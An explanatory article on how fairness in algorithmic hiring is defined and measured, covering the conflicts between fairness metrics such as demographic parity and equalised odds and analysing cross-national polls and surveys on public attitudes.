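# Cross-Cultural Disagreement About Fairness in Algorithmic Hiring

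## What hiring algorithms decide and what "fair" can mean

A hiring algorithm is software that screens, scores, ranks or interviews job applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Employers in many countries use such software, and people in those countries disagree about what would make it fair. They disagree partly about which groups need protection and partly about how to measure fairness. Researchers have proposed several fairness measures, which are formulas for checking whether selections treat two groups equally in a stated respect. These measures give conflicting results on ordinary data, and surveys show that the public in different countries favours different measures.

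### Where the software sits and who sets its rules

Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide hiring into four stages. The first is sourcing, where software helps write job advertisements, determines who sees them online, and ranks possible candidates. Screening then narrows the pool using CV scoring, questionnaires, chatbots that ask basic questions, computer games that yield a competency score, and models that infer personality traits from candidates' words, tone of voice and facial expressions in recorded video interviews. At the selection stage, employers run background checks and use tools that estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Evaluation happens after hiring, but it affects later applicants because screening software learns to predict ratings and length of service from data on current staff.

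Unfairness at the advertising stage is especially hard to spot because people who never saw the advertisement never applied, so they don't appear in rejection figures.

Hiring has become more automated. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works and describes how the software changed. It first scored one CV against one job, then ranked long lists, and then developed into "recruiting agents" built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots). These agents can search for candidates, compare them and choose their own next step. None of the 40 works tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

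Estimates of how many employers use hiring algorithms depend on what is counted. SHRM, a US-based association for HR staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. A 2021 Harvard Business School survey, cited in *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), found that 63% of employers had a "recruitment management system", with 75% in the United States, 58% in the United Kingdom and 54% in Germany. This category is wider because it also includes older filtering and ranking software.

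Up to three organisations set the rules of a single hiring system. A developer trains the underlying model, a vendor turns it into a hiring product and chooses what the product will predict, and the employer supplies the job criteria and the cut-off. For example, in an experiment on interview transcripts, Rao and colleagues wrote a prompt defining "hireability" and three other traits, each on a five-point scale, and gave it to models from OpenAI and Google. The prompt set the criteria, but how the models applied them depended on training in which the researchers had no part.

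With three parties involved, it is easy for none of them to deliberately choose a fairness measure. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that many smaller companies and government agencies use LLMs "out-of-the-box", without a hiring vendor. When there is a vendor, its claims about reducing bias may be unreliable. A 2020 review of commercial products by Raghavan and colleagues, as summarised by Rao and colleagues, found that such claims often lacked evidence and used vague or inconsistent definitions of bias. Employers may also leave the people who know most about hiring out of these decisions. In the SHRM survey, 52% of organisations did not involve their HR department in AI strategy at all.

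### Four measures applied to one set of applicants

Removing gender, race and similar attributes from the data given to hiring software usually doesn't hide them, because other information in the file gives them away. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for that reason. Amazon dropped a hiring model that had learned from records of mostly male hires and marked down CVs containing phrases like "women's chess club". So researchers mostly assess fairness by looking at who gets selected.

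Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for 60 places, and 100 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, here 50% for men and 20% for women. (The numbers are invented, and the example would work equally well if women had the higher rate.) In the notation used here, $\hat{Y}=1$ means "selected", $Y=1$ means "qualified", and $A$ is the applicant's group, $m$ or $w$. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) give formulas for four measures in a similar hiring scenario.

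Equal number holds when the employer selects the same count of people from each group, however many applied:

$$|\{\hat{Y}=1, A=m\}| = |\{\hat{Y}=1, A=w\}|$$

Sasaki and colleagues call this "quantitative parity". Fairness researchers have mostly ignored it, though it resembles some kinds of affirmative action.

Demographic parity holds when the employer selects the same share of each group's applicants:

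$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w)$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only the qualified. It holds when the employer selects the same share of each group's qualified applicants:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w)$$

Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition to equal opportunity. The employer must also select the same share of each group's unqualified applicants:

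$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=w)$$

Here are five ways to fill the 60 places. The screener always correctly identifies who is qualified in the first three, but makes mistakes in the last two.

| Screener | Qualified men (of 100) | Unqualified men (of 100) | Qualified women (of 20) | Unqualified women (of 80) | Measures satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Equal number |
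| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Demographic parity |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Errs | 35 | 18 | 7 | 0 | Equal opportunity |
| Errs | 35 | 10 | 7 | 8 | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for 60 places, and 100 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. Selecting equal numbers means taking 30 men and 30 women, so 10 unqualified women get places while 70 qualified men are rejected. Demographic parity means taking 20% of each group, or 40 men and 20 women. Everyone selected can be qualified, but every qualified woman gets a place and only 40% of the qualified men do. Equal opportunity gives each qualified applicant a 50% chance regardless of gender, so 50 men and 10 women are selected. That is 25% of all the men who applied but only 10% of the women.

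Each of these outcomes leaves somebody with a reasonable-sounding complaint, and that is with a screener that never makes a mistake about anyone.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds differ only when the screener makes mistakes. Suppose a screener selects 35 of 100 qualified men and 7 of 20 qualified women. This satisfies equal opportunity, because 35% of the qualified people in each group are selected. But if it also selects 18 of 100 unqualified men and none of the 80 unqualified women, it fails equalised odds. If it instead selected 10 of those unqualified men and 8 of those unqualified women, it would select 10% of the unqualified people in each group and satisfy both measures.

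### Why the measures conflict

No useful screener can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when base rates differ between groups. To satisfy both, it would have to select qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

Call the share of qualified applicants that a screener selects its true positive rate, TPR, and the share of unqualified applicants that it selects its false positive rate, FPR. If a group has base rate $b$, then

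$$\text{selection rate} = \text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)$$

Under equalised odds, men and women share the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtract the women's selection rate from the men's and most of the terms cancel:

$$\text{gap in selection rates} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times (b_m - b_w)$$

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. Because the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, which means the screener picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. With 300 applicants and 60 places, it would select 20% of each group: 20 qualified men, 20 unqualified men, 4 qualified women and 16 unqualified women. This satisfies both measures but fills 36 of the 60 places with unqualified people.

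Demographic parity and plain equal opportunity, however, can both hold. If an employer selects 40 qualified men, 8 qualified women and 12 unqualified women, it has selected 20% of each group and 40% of the qualified people in each group, which satisfies both criteria. But this treats women badly, because 12 qualified women are passed over for 12 unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues' first objection to demographic parity concerns this kind of case, in which an employer chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other but selects the same percentage of each. They add that this can happen without ill will when the software has little training data on the smaller group.

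The conflict is also less severe than "impossible" suggests, because the proof assumes exact equality. The last selection in the table satisfies equalised odds and has selection rates of 22.5% for men and 15% for women, a gap of 7.5 percentage points, which matches the formula (0.25 × 0.30). Somebody willing to permit a gap of that size can have both equalised odds and a somewhat useful screener. If the permitted gap were five points, the screener would have to be weaker, with a TPR at most about 17 points above its FPR. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a gap to permit, and some legal tests of bias allow one.

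Two better-known impossibility results often come up in this debate, but they concern other measures. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) studies scores rather than yes-or-no selections and considers three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means for example that about 70% of the men who score 70% turn out to be qualified, and likewise for the women. The other two, called balance conditions, require that qualified people get the same average score in both groups and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when a human panel assigns them instead of software.

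Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly set demographic parity aside as a different requirement. Their exception for perfect prediction does not guarantee demographic parity, since the perfect screener picked 50 men and 10 women.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked at scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. The measure there is predictive parity, which in hiring terms means that the same share of selected people turn out to be qualified in each group. Write PPV for that share, and FNR for the share of qualified people whom the screener misses (so FNR is 1 − TPR). Then

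$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV is the same in both groups and $b$ is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. In the hiring case, the selection that satisfies equalised odds has unequal PPV, since 35 of the 45 chosen men are qualified (78%) but only 7 of the 15 chosen women (47%). An employer who reviewed the new staff after a year would find the women doing worse on average, and might draw the wrong conclusion about women.

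Researchers are still studying what is achievable near these limits. For example, Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, examine what becomes possible when calibration and equalised odds need to hold only approximately.

### Who counts as qualified

Equal opportunity and equalised odds both require knowing who is qualified, which employers mostly don't know. In Sasaki and colleagues' scenario, "qualified" means achieving high sales after a year in the job. Nobody can know this when the hiring decision is made, and nobody ever finds out for the rejected applicants. Equal number and demographic parity are more practical because anyone with the lists of applicants and hires can check them.

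Developers use a stand-in instead. According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, earlier tests of LLM screeners counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with human ratings or past hiring decisions. Fabris and colleagues collect evidence that such records are skewed. They report that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and black employees, and that people who get on well with their manager tend to be rated higher, which hurts groups with few members in management.

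Errors in the records can greatly distort the measures. In the earlier example, the perfect screener selected 50 of 100 qualified men and 10 of 20 qualified women. If past raters overlooked half of the qualified women, then 40 were actually qualified, and the employer selected only a quarter of them, compared with half of the qualified men. An equal opportunity check using the same records would miss this disparity because, according to those records, the employer selected half of the qualified people in each group.

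Much of the argument over demographic parity depends on why base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues' second objection is that, when they do, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which can hardly be discriminatory. This is convincing if the recorded base rates are accurate. If they reflect biased ratings, the "perfect" predictor simply reproduces those ratings. If they are accurate but reflect, say, unequal schooling, people will disagree about whether an employer should have to compensate for it. Chouldechova rejects demographic parity for predicting crime but considers it well suited to employment, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required.

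An employer can't tell from these measures alone which of these situations it is in. Hardt and colleagues prove that quite different causal processes can produce identical joint statistics of group, qualification and selection. They call the measures "oblivious" because the measures depend only on those statistics.

### Fairness and perceived fairness

People's judgments of fairness can depend on why groups differ, which the four formulas ignore. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants to rate imaginary cancer-detection models. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was 88% accurate and one trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined models: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. When the single-race models were equally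 accurate, or their accuracy wasn't given, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the single-race models differed, participants tended to rate the combined model that kept the difference as fairer, and their ratings shifted with what they thought had caused it. The study concerned medicine and recruited through an engineering department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so its results may not hold for job applicants in general. But it suggests that people don't judge fairness by applying just one of the four formulas.

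Organisational psychologists distinguish three kinds of justice that people consider when they judge hiring. Distributive justice is fairness in who gets the job, judged against a norm such as merit, equality or need. Procedural justice is fairness in how the employer reached the decision, for example whether it applied the same rules to everyone. Interpersonal justice is fairness in how the employer treated the applicant during the process, including basic respect and a proper explanation. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) traces these ideas to work by Morton Deutsch, Gerald Leventhal, and Robert Bies and Joseph Moag in the 1970s and 1980s, and calls the third kind "interactional justice".

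All four fairness measures deal with outcomes. If a video-interview tool rejects an applicant within a minute and gives no reason, the applicant may have no complaint under any of these measures but may still feel badly treated.

Fairness perception, then, is what people judge to be fair, and it can differ from what a formula certifies. It can also differ from what *is* fair. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, tested this on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Participants rated a hiring algorithm as fairer when they learned how it reached its decisions as well as what it decided. That held even when the explanation revealed that gender was one of the main features it used. An employer could apparently raise its fairness ratings by openly describing a discriminatory process, which is a good reason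 not to treat such ratings as the last word. (Faced with a trade-off, the same participants preferred equal rates of wrongly rejecting qualified people over equal selection rates, so they leaned towards equal opportunity and away from demographic parity.)

Perceptions still matter. Lindermayr and colleagues argue that people will not trust a system they see as unjust, whatever formal fairness criteria it meets. But evidence that most people in a place think a system is fair is at best partial evidence that it is fair.

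### Value specification

Anyone who builds or buys a hiring algorithm has to settle these matters, even if only by accepting a default. Value specification means deciding which values a system should follow and stating them precisely enough for engineers to build it and for somebody else to check it. "The software treats all candidates fairly" is too vague for either purpose, while "The CV screen selects qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than five percentage points apart" is much more useful, provided "qualified" is also defined.

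A fairness standard for a hiring algorithm specifies three things: the protected groups (those whose treatment the employer must check), the fairness measure, and the permitted gap. People can agree on one part and disagree on the others. Two countries might both want demographic parity, but one applies it to caste while the other has never considered caste. The choice of measure also reflects values. *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2021) argues that people who start from different values need different procedures for deciding fairly.

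*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) bases a design framework on job seekers' fairness concerns and argues that existing "fair" hiring algorithms oversimplify recruitment. They tend to overlook how attributes such as age and gender combine, so a system might pass a check on women and a check on older people while failing older women. They also overlook how effects build up across stages. Suppose an advertising tool, a CV screen and a video interview each let women through at 90% of the rate for men. Each stage looks close to demographic parity, but over all three, women get through at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the men's rate. A usable standard therefore has to specify which stage it covers, or that it covers the whole process. Covering the whole process requires data from every stage, which quite possibly nobody has if the advertising platform, the screening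 vendor and the employer are separate companies.

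## Opinion polls on AI, bias and hiring

Few large polls about AI include a question on hiring, but the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 did ask whether people trust AI not to discriminate. It surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. In India and China, 80% of respondents said they trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with 41% in the United States and 33% in Sweden.

### Trust in AI and trust in people

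Ipsos also asked whether respondents trusted *people* not to discriminate, and the answers varied between countries at least as much as the answers about AI. The AI answers alone are therefore not enough to conclude that Indians think machines are fair and Swedes don't.

| Country | Trust AI not to discriminate | Trust people not to discriminate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 81% | −1 |
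| China | 80% | 69% | +11 |
| Brazil | 57% | 31% | +26 |
| United States | 41% | 38% | +3 |
| Great Britain | 38% | 41% | −3 |
| Sweden | 33% | 24% | +9 |

Swedish respondents are suspicious of AI, but more suspicious of people. The last column is a better measure of attitudes to machines than the first, because it cancels out anything that raises or lowers both answers equally, such as a trusting temperament or a belief that discrimination is rare in one's own country. Ranking the countries by this column gives a quite different order. Swedish respondents give AI a nine-point advantage over people, while Indian respondents give it none.

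Brazil has by far the largest difference, with 57% of Brazilians trusting AI not to discriminate and only 31% trusting other people not to. The figure for AI is well below India's 80%, so the difference seems to reflect low trust in people more than enthusiasm for AI. This matters in hiring, where the alternative to an algorithm is usually a human recruiter. Someone who expects recruiters to discriminate might reasonably accept software that they think is somewhat biased too.

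Only 41% of Britons trust people to be impartial, and almost as many, 38%, trust AI to be. Ipsos' *The British reserve* presents the AI figure as evidence of a "deep-seated trust deficit" around the technology. That figure can mislead on its own, because the deficit has little to do with AI in particular.

Ipsos polls usually find that people think AI is less likely than humans to discriminate. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 54% of respondents in the 2025 edition trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted people. Ipsos (2024) reported that people in 29 of 32 countries saw humans as more likely to discriminate than AI.

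The small differences in the table don't mean much because Ipsos surveyed about 735 people per country on average, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of three to four points. National totals also don't show how individuals combined their answers. The totals for Brazil imply that at least 26% of respondents trust AI but not people. In India the share could be anywhere from zero to 19%, so "about equal" might describe most Indians' views, or two sizeable minorities with opposite views might cancel each other out.

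### Software that selects applicants

The best multi-country source for views on hiring itself is a survey of the European Union. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024) reports interviews with 26,415 people in all 27 member states between 25 April and 22 May 2024. Interviewers asked how positively or negatively people saw the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for eight workplace activities. For selecting job applicants, 57% saw the use of these technologies negatively and 36% saw it positively.

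Overall, 62% of the same people took a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, and 67% liked the idea of using digital technology to improve workers' safety. Approval fell as the software gained more power over individuals, from 49% for allocating tasks and shifts to 43% for gathering extra information on applicants, 36% for selecting them and 16% for firing workers automatically.

Countries differ a good deal on the two hiring questions:

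| Country | Positive about gathering information on applicants | Positive about selecting applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 65% | 52% |
| Sweden | 68% | 45% |
| Cyprus | 54% | 45% |
| EU average | 43% | 36% |
| Lithuania | 37% | 31% |
| Slovenia | 37% | 31% |
| France | 27% | 25% |

Finland was also near the bottom, with 29% of respondents positive about selection and 66% negative. Only France had a higher negative share, at 67%. Each country had just under 1,000 interviews on average, so the order of Lithuania, Slovenia and Finland could easily be due to chance, but the gap between France and Malta could not. A majority was negative in 23 of the 27 countries.

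Sweden has the lowest trust in AI's impartiality in the Ipsos poll, yet it is among the EU countries most willing to let software select applicants. The comparison is loose because the two surveys were two years apart and used different samples, and some respondents could have taken "digital technologies" to mean something as simple as a keyword filter. Swedes trust people even less than AI, so they may expect some bias whoever does the choosing. They may also care more about speed or convenience. Either way, a country's trust in unbiased AI is a poor guide to whether its people will accept a hiring algorithm.

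Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain the differences either. They could explain the views of Finns, only 32% of whom agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace, the lowest share in the EU. But 65% of Lithuanians agreed, one of the highest shares, and they were nearly as unenthusiastic as Finns about software selecting applicants. Lithuanians apparently have some other objection, which could concern fairness, privacy or the lack of human contact. The survey had no follow-up question about their reasons.

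There was more agreement about rules. Across the EU, 74% said that prohibiting fully automated decisions would be important for managing digital technology at work, with national figures ranging from 61% in Portugal to 85% in Austria and Luxembourg. In Cyprus, where people view selection software relatively favourably, it was 65%. The question covered all workplace decisions, and calling a rule important is a bit weaker than voting for it. Still, the answers suggest that many Europeans who disagree about whether software should help choose staff agree that it shouldn't do so alone. None of the four fairness measures captures this view, which concerns procedural justice.

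Only 18% of respondents with a current or past job said digital technologies had been used to hire workers where they worked, so most respondents were judging something they had never knowingly encountered.

The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), left out most of these findings, including the negative result on selecting applicants. It also stated that a majority "supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work". The closest result in the full report is that 53% agreed these technologies *can* be used to make accurate decisions, which a person can believe without wanting them used.

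### More recent polls

A newer survey covers hiring in several countries, but its respondents are not a sample of the general public. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body, found that 52% of its respondents in India were confident about AI algorithms in hiring, compared with 43% globally (IANS, *Organisations must ensure AI hiring processes are fair and transparent*, 2026). Confidence differed more between age groups in India than between India and the world. Among Indian respondents, 54% of Gen Z (born from the late 1990s on) were confident that AI could support fair and unbiased hiring, compared with 48% of millennials and 27% of Gen X, who are mostly in their late forties and fifties.

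If the 52% and the figures by generation come from the same question, about two thirds or more of the Indian respondents must have been Gen Z, because a smaller share would give a lower average. Differences between India and the world could then partly reflect differences between younger and older accountants.

Two much larger polls, each covering 37 countries, appeared in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents results from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and stresses pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Five days later, the polling company Gallup published more positive results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries. According to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll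 finds* (Chalfant, 2026), positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in the Gallup poll.

These results can both be right, since someone can like AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. But neither headline is about discrimination, and Pew's chapters don't address whether a CV screen treats women fairly. They cover awareness of AI, young people's views, general concern, and trust in China, the United States and the EU to regulate it.

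Academic surveys have also not yet covered AI in hiring. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) coordinates a shared questionnaire across many countries. The 2024 version, *Digital Societies I* (2023), includes AI questions on job losses, surgery by robots and driverless cars, and optional ones on talking to an AI and checking what it produces, but none on hiring. It also measures how much respondents trust other people, so researchers could use it to test whether people who are generally trusting are also more comfortable with machines.

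### Agreement bias and panel bias

People in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others, whatever the statement is. Survey researchers call this agreement bias or acquiescence. It is a particular problem for polls that count "agree" as trust, like the Ipsos one.

A crude model gives a sense of how much it could matter. Suppose a share $s$ of respondents agree with everything, and a share $t$ of the rest agree because they mean it. Then

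$$\text{observed agreement} = s + (1-s)\,t$$

Suppose too that nobody in Sweden agrees automatically, so that the Swedish 33% is entirely sincere. For sincere trust in India to be equally low, 70% of Indian respondents would have to agree with everything. That can't be the case, because only 63% of Indians in the same Ipsos poll agreed that AI products made them nervous. If all 63% were automatic agreers, sincere trust among the remaining Indians would be about 46%, which is still above Sweden's figure. So agreement bias of this kind could explain most of the 47-point gap between the two countries, but not all of it. (A milder habit, where people agree only when they are unsure, is harder to put limits on.)

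The comparison between AI and people is more reliable. In this model, automatic agreement shrinks the difference between the two answers but can't reverse it. Even in the extreme case, correcting for it would widen India's one-point difference to less than three points.

The wording of a question can greatly change how worried a country appears. In India, 63% agreed that AI made them nervous, but in an earlier Pew survey only 19% said they were mainly concerned about AI, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. These answers don't contradict each other, because people can be nervous about AI and still be mostly excited. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in opinion, since nervousness in India rose by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos surveys, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Eurobarometer question is less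 vulnerable to agreement bias because it offered a scale from very positive to very negative instead of a statement to agree with.

Another problem is that online surveys reach only people who have internet access and join survey panels, and in poorer countries those people tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI gives the example of Nigeria, one of the 47 countries in an online survey of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Ipsos also relies heavily on online panels.

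The Eurobarometer data show why overrepresenting better-educated people in a panel could inflate measured support for AI. About 70% of Europeans who stayed in education until at least age 20 agreed that robots and AI are good for society, compared with 45% of those who left by 15. In a country divided equally between two such groups, the true figure would be 57.5%, but a panel drawing nine tenths of its members from the better-educated group would report 67.5%.

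Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* partly addresses this objection. It states that people in emerging economies were more trusting of AI even after the researchers controlled for age and education, so having more young graduates in the sample doesn't fully explain the pattern. But these controls only compare panel members with each other. They can't show what a farm worker without internet access thinks, and farm workers who do join online panels are probably unusual in other ways.

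Pew Research Center (2025) reports that it recruits US respondents by randomly sampling home addresses and interviews some of them by telephone, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. In its 25-country survey that year, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, whereas more than half of the respondents in the 2025 Ipsos survey said they had a good understanding of what AI is. The countries and questions differ, but the gap is what one would expect if online panels like Ipsos's attract people who are keener on technology.

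### Trust and conceptions of fairness

Even with a perfect sample and neutral wording, a poll about trust in AI would not measure the main disagreement, which is over what counts as fair. Suppose an employer hires half of the qualified applicants in each group, but a smaller share of all female applicants than of all male applicants. This satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, so supporters of the two standards would disagree about whether the employer discriminated. Both might still tell Ipsos that they trust AI not to discriminate, even though they want different hiring software.

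An Indian and a Swede could also want the same fairness measure for the same protected groups and disagree only about whether AI is likely to meet it. The 47-point gap in trust would then not reflect any disagreement about fairness. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by asking people to choose between specific measures.

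## Surveys that ask people to choose a fairness measure

One survey, *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States to choose a fairness measure. French respondents leaned towards equal number, while Japanese and American respondents leaned towards equal opportunity. In China, the most popular measure changed with the situation. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear that they reflect different ideas of fairness, because the questionnaire had flaws and only 1,532 of the 4,000 respondents showed that they understood the measures.

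### Four measures in four countries

A marketing company recruited the respondents from its registered users, matching each country's mix of ages and genders. Respondents took the survey in their own language. They first read an explanation of each measure under a plainer name. For example, demographic parity was called "equal ratio", and equal opportunity was called "equal probability for qualified candidates". They then answered two multiple-choice questions on each measure to test whether they had understood it.

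Respondents then considered three scenarios. In the first, a recruiter at a sales company has far more male applicants than female ones, and men have sold more on average in their first year. Group sizes and base rates both differ, so the measures conflict. In the second, a teacher wants to reward good artwork but suspects that some pupils get help from parents who are artists. The third concerns awards for male and female employees with high sales. For each scenario, respondents rated their agreement with each measure on a seven-point scale, then picked the one they would adopt or answered "adopt a different rule".

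| Country | Passed the comprehension test (of 1,000) | Leaning in the hiring scenario | Chose the same measure in all three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Varied by scenario | 39.5% |
| France | 240 | Equal number | 34.6% |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity | 40.1% |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity | 30.3% |

Sasaki and colleagues used a chi-square test to check for differences between countries. The test compares the observed choices with those expected if country made no difference. For hiring, the p-value was 3.4 × 10⁻³⁷. The equivalent for gender was 0.44, so there was no sign that men and women chose differently overall. Religion didn't seem to matter either, with p-values between 0.18 and 0.61 within the four countries.

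A tiny p-value only shows that a difference is probably real, and says little about its size. A common measure of size is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association):

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents and $k$ is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns in the table of answers. If the hiring test covered all five possible answers from the 1,532 people who passed, the published p-value implies a $\chi^2$ of about 205 and a $V$ of about 0.21. The same calculation for gender gives a $V$ of about 0.05, which is roughly what chance alone would produce. So a person's country clearly matters more than their gender, but it still doesn't help much in guessing their choice.

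The paper shows the hiring choices in a bar chart without printed percentages. The chart's scale ends at 40%, so no measure had majority support in any of the four countries. Most French respondents picked something other than equal numbers, so it would be an overstatement to say that the French want equal numbers.

Many respondents also chose different measures in different scenarios. The hiring and award scenarios are both about men, women and sales, yet only 44% of American and 55% of Chinese respondents chose the same measure in both, with France and Japan in between. People may think that jobs and prizes call for different rules, or many of them may have had no settled preference. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the results can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

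The paper's findings about smaller groups are much weaker. Its charts give one star to any result with a p-value below 0.5, rather than the usual 0.05, so half of all comparisons between identical groups would get a star. The paper also reports that white respondents in China and Japan often chose equal number, but only 17 such people passed the comprehension test.

### Comprehension and a wording error

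To pass the test, respondents had to answer at least five of the eight questions correctly. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed every answer would have about a 2.7% chance of passing. Someone who understood only half of the material, with a perfect grasp of two measures, would get four answers right and need just one correct guess on the other four questions. Their chance of passing would be $1-(3/4)^4$, or about 68%.

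The English questionnaire also contains a serious mistake. Its explanation of "Equal Ratio" repeats the explanation of "Equal Number" word for word, with only the name changed. It therefore tells readers that demographic parity means selecting 100 men and 100 women, however many applied. The worked example below it does describe demographic parity, as does the short reminder in the hiring scenario, so the explanation is clearly a copying error. (There is another in the explanation of equal opportunity, where one sentence gives the name of equalised odds by mistake.)

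It is unclear from the paper whether respondents saw this text or the mistake was made only when the authors prepared the appendix. The difference matters a lot, because a reader who trusted the explanation would get two test questions wrong. One describes 100 applicants from one group and 50 from another and asks which selection satisfies Equal Ratio. The correct answer is 20 and 10, but such a reader would choose 20 and 20. The next question has the same problem. The reader would then have to get five of the remaining six questions right to pass, and only 28% of Americans passed. Scores for each question would help, because if Americans did unusually badly on those two, they probably saw the faulty text.

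This can't fully explain the low scores, because the French pass rate was even lower, at 24%, and French respondents read a translation that may not have contained the same error.

Sasaki and colleagues found that people who scored low on the comprehension test picked equal number more often, and they suggest that many of them answered at random. They dropped everyone who failed and report that this did not significantly change the results, which is some reassurance that the filtering didn't create the differences between countries. But the filtering left only 240 French respondents. Even if those 240 were a random sample of the French public, a result near 40% would have a margin of error of about six points.

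The respondents weren't a random sample, and those who passed differ in education between countries. About 72% of the Chinese respondents who passed had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 50% of the Americans. Across all four countries together, graduates chose equal opportunity more often, so education might explain some of the differences between countries. But within countries, education had little detectable effect on the hiring choice except in China, so the overall pattern for education could just as easily be a side effect of country. The education figures also need care because the paper lists 44 French respondents with some post-secondary education but reports that 69 of them passed.

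### Whether the French preference is real

French respondents' ratings give reason to doubt that they strongly prefer equal number. In China, Japan and the United States, people disagreed with equal number slightly more than with the other measures, but in France the four ratings barely differed. French respondents apparently found all four measures acceptable and then had to pick one.

People who are indifferent may well choose whatever is easiest or comes first. Equal number was the easiest measure, because it requires only counting, and it came first in the explanations, the ratings and the final question. The paper doesn't mention varying the order between respondents.

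The consistency of people's answers rules out pure guessing. If everyone chose at random among four measures, the share choosing the same one in all three scenarios would be

$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

The actual shares were 30% to 40%. But someone who always ticks the first box, or always picks the only measure they understood, is also perfectly consistent.

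Could such people explain the French result entirely? Suppose that a share $c$ of French respondents always chose equal number out of habit and everyone else chose at random. To match the observed consistency of 34.6%,

$$c + \frac{1-c}{16} = 0.346$$

which gives a $c$ of about 30%. Equal number would then have received about 48% of French choices in every scenario, which is more than the paper's chart has room for. So some French respondents must have stuck with other measures, and at least part of the consistency reflects something other than a habit of choosing equal number. A smaller group of habitual first-box tickers could still have put equal number ahead, though, because the answers were spread over several options.

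The best counterargument is that Americans leaned towards equal opportunity, although their pass rate was nearly as low as France's and, judging by the questionnaire, they saw the options in the same order. Order and difficulty alone therefore can't explain the French result. The further difference between the two countries might be a real attachment to equal numbers in France, a greater readiness there to accept all four measures, or just the French translation.

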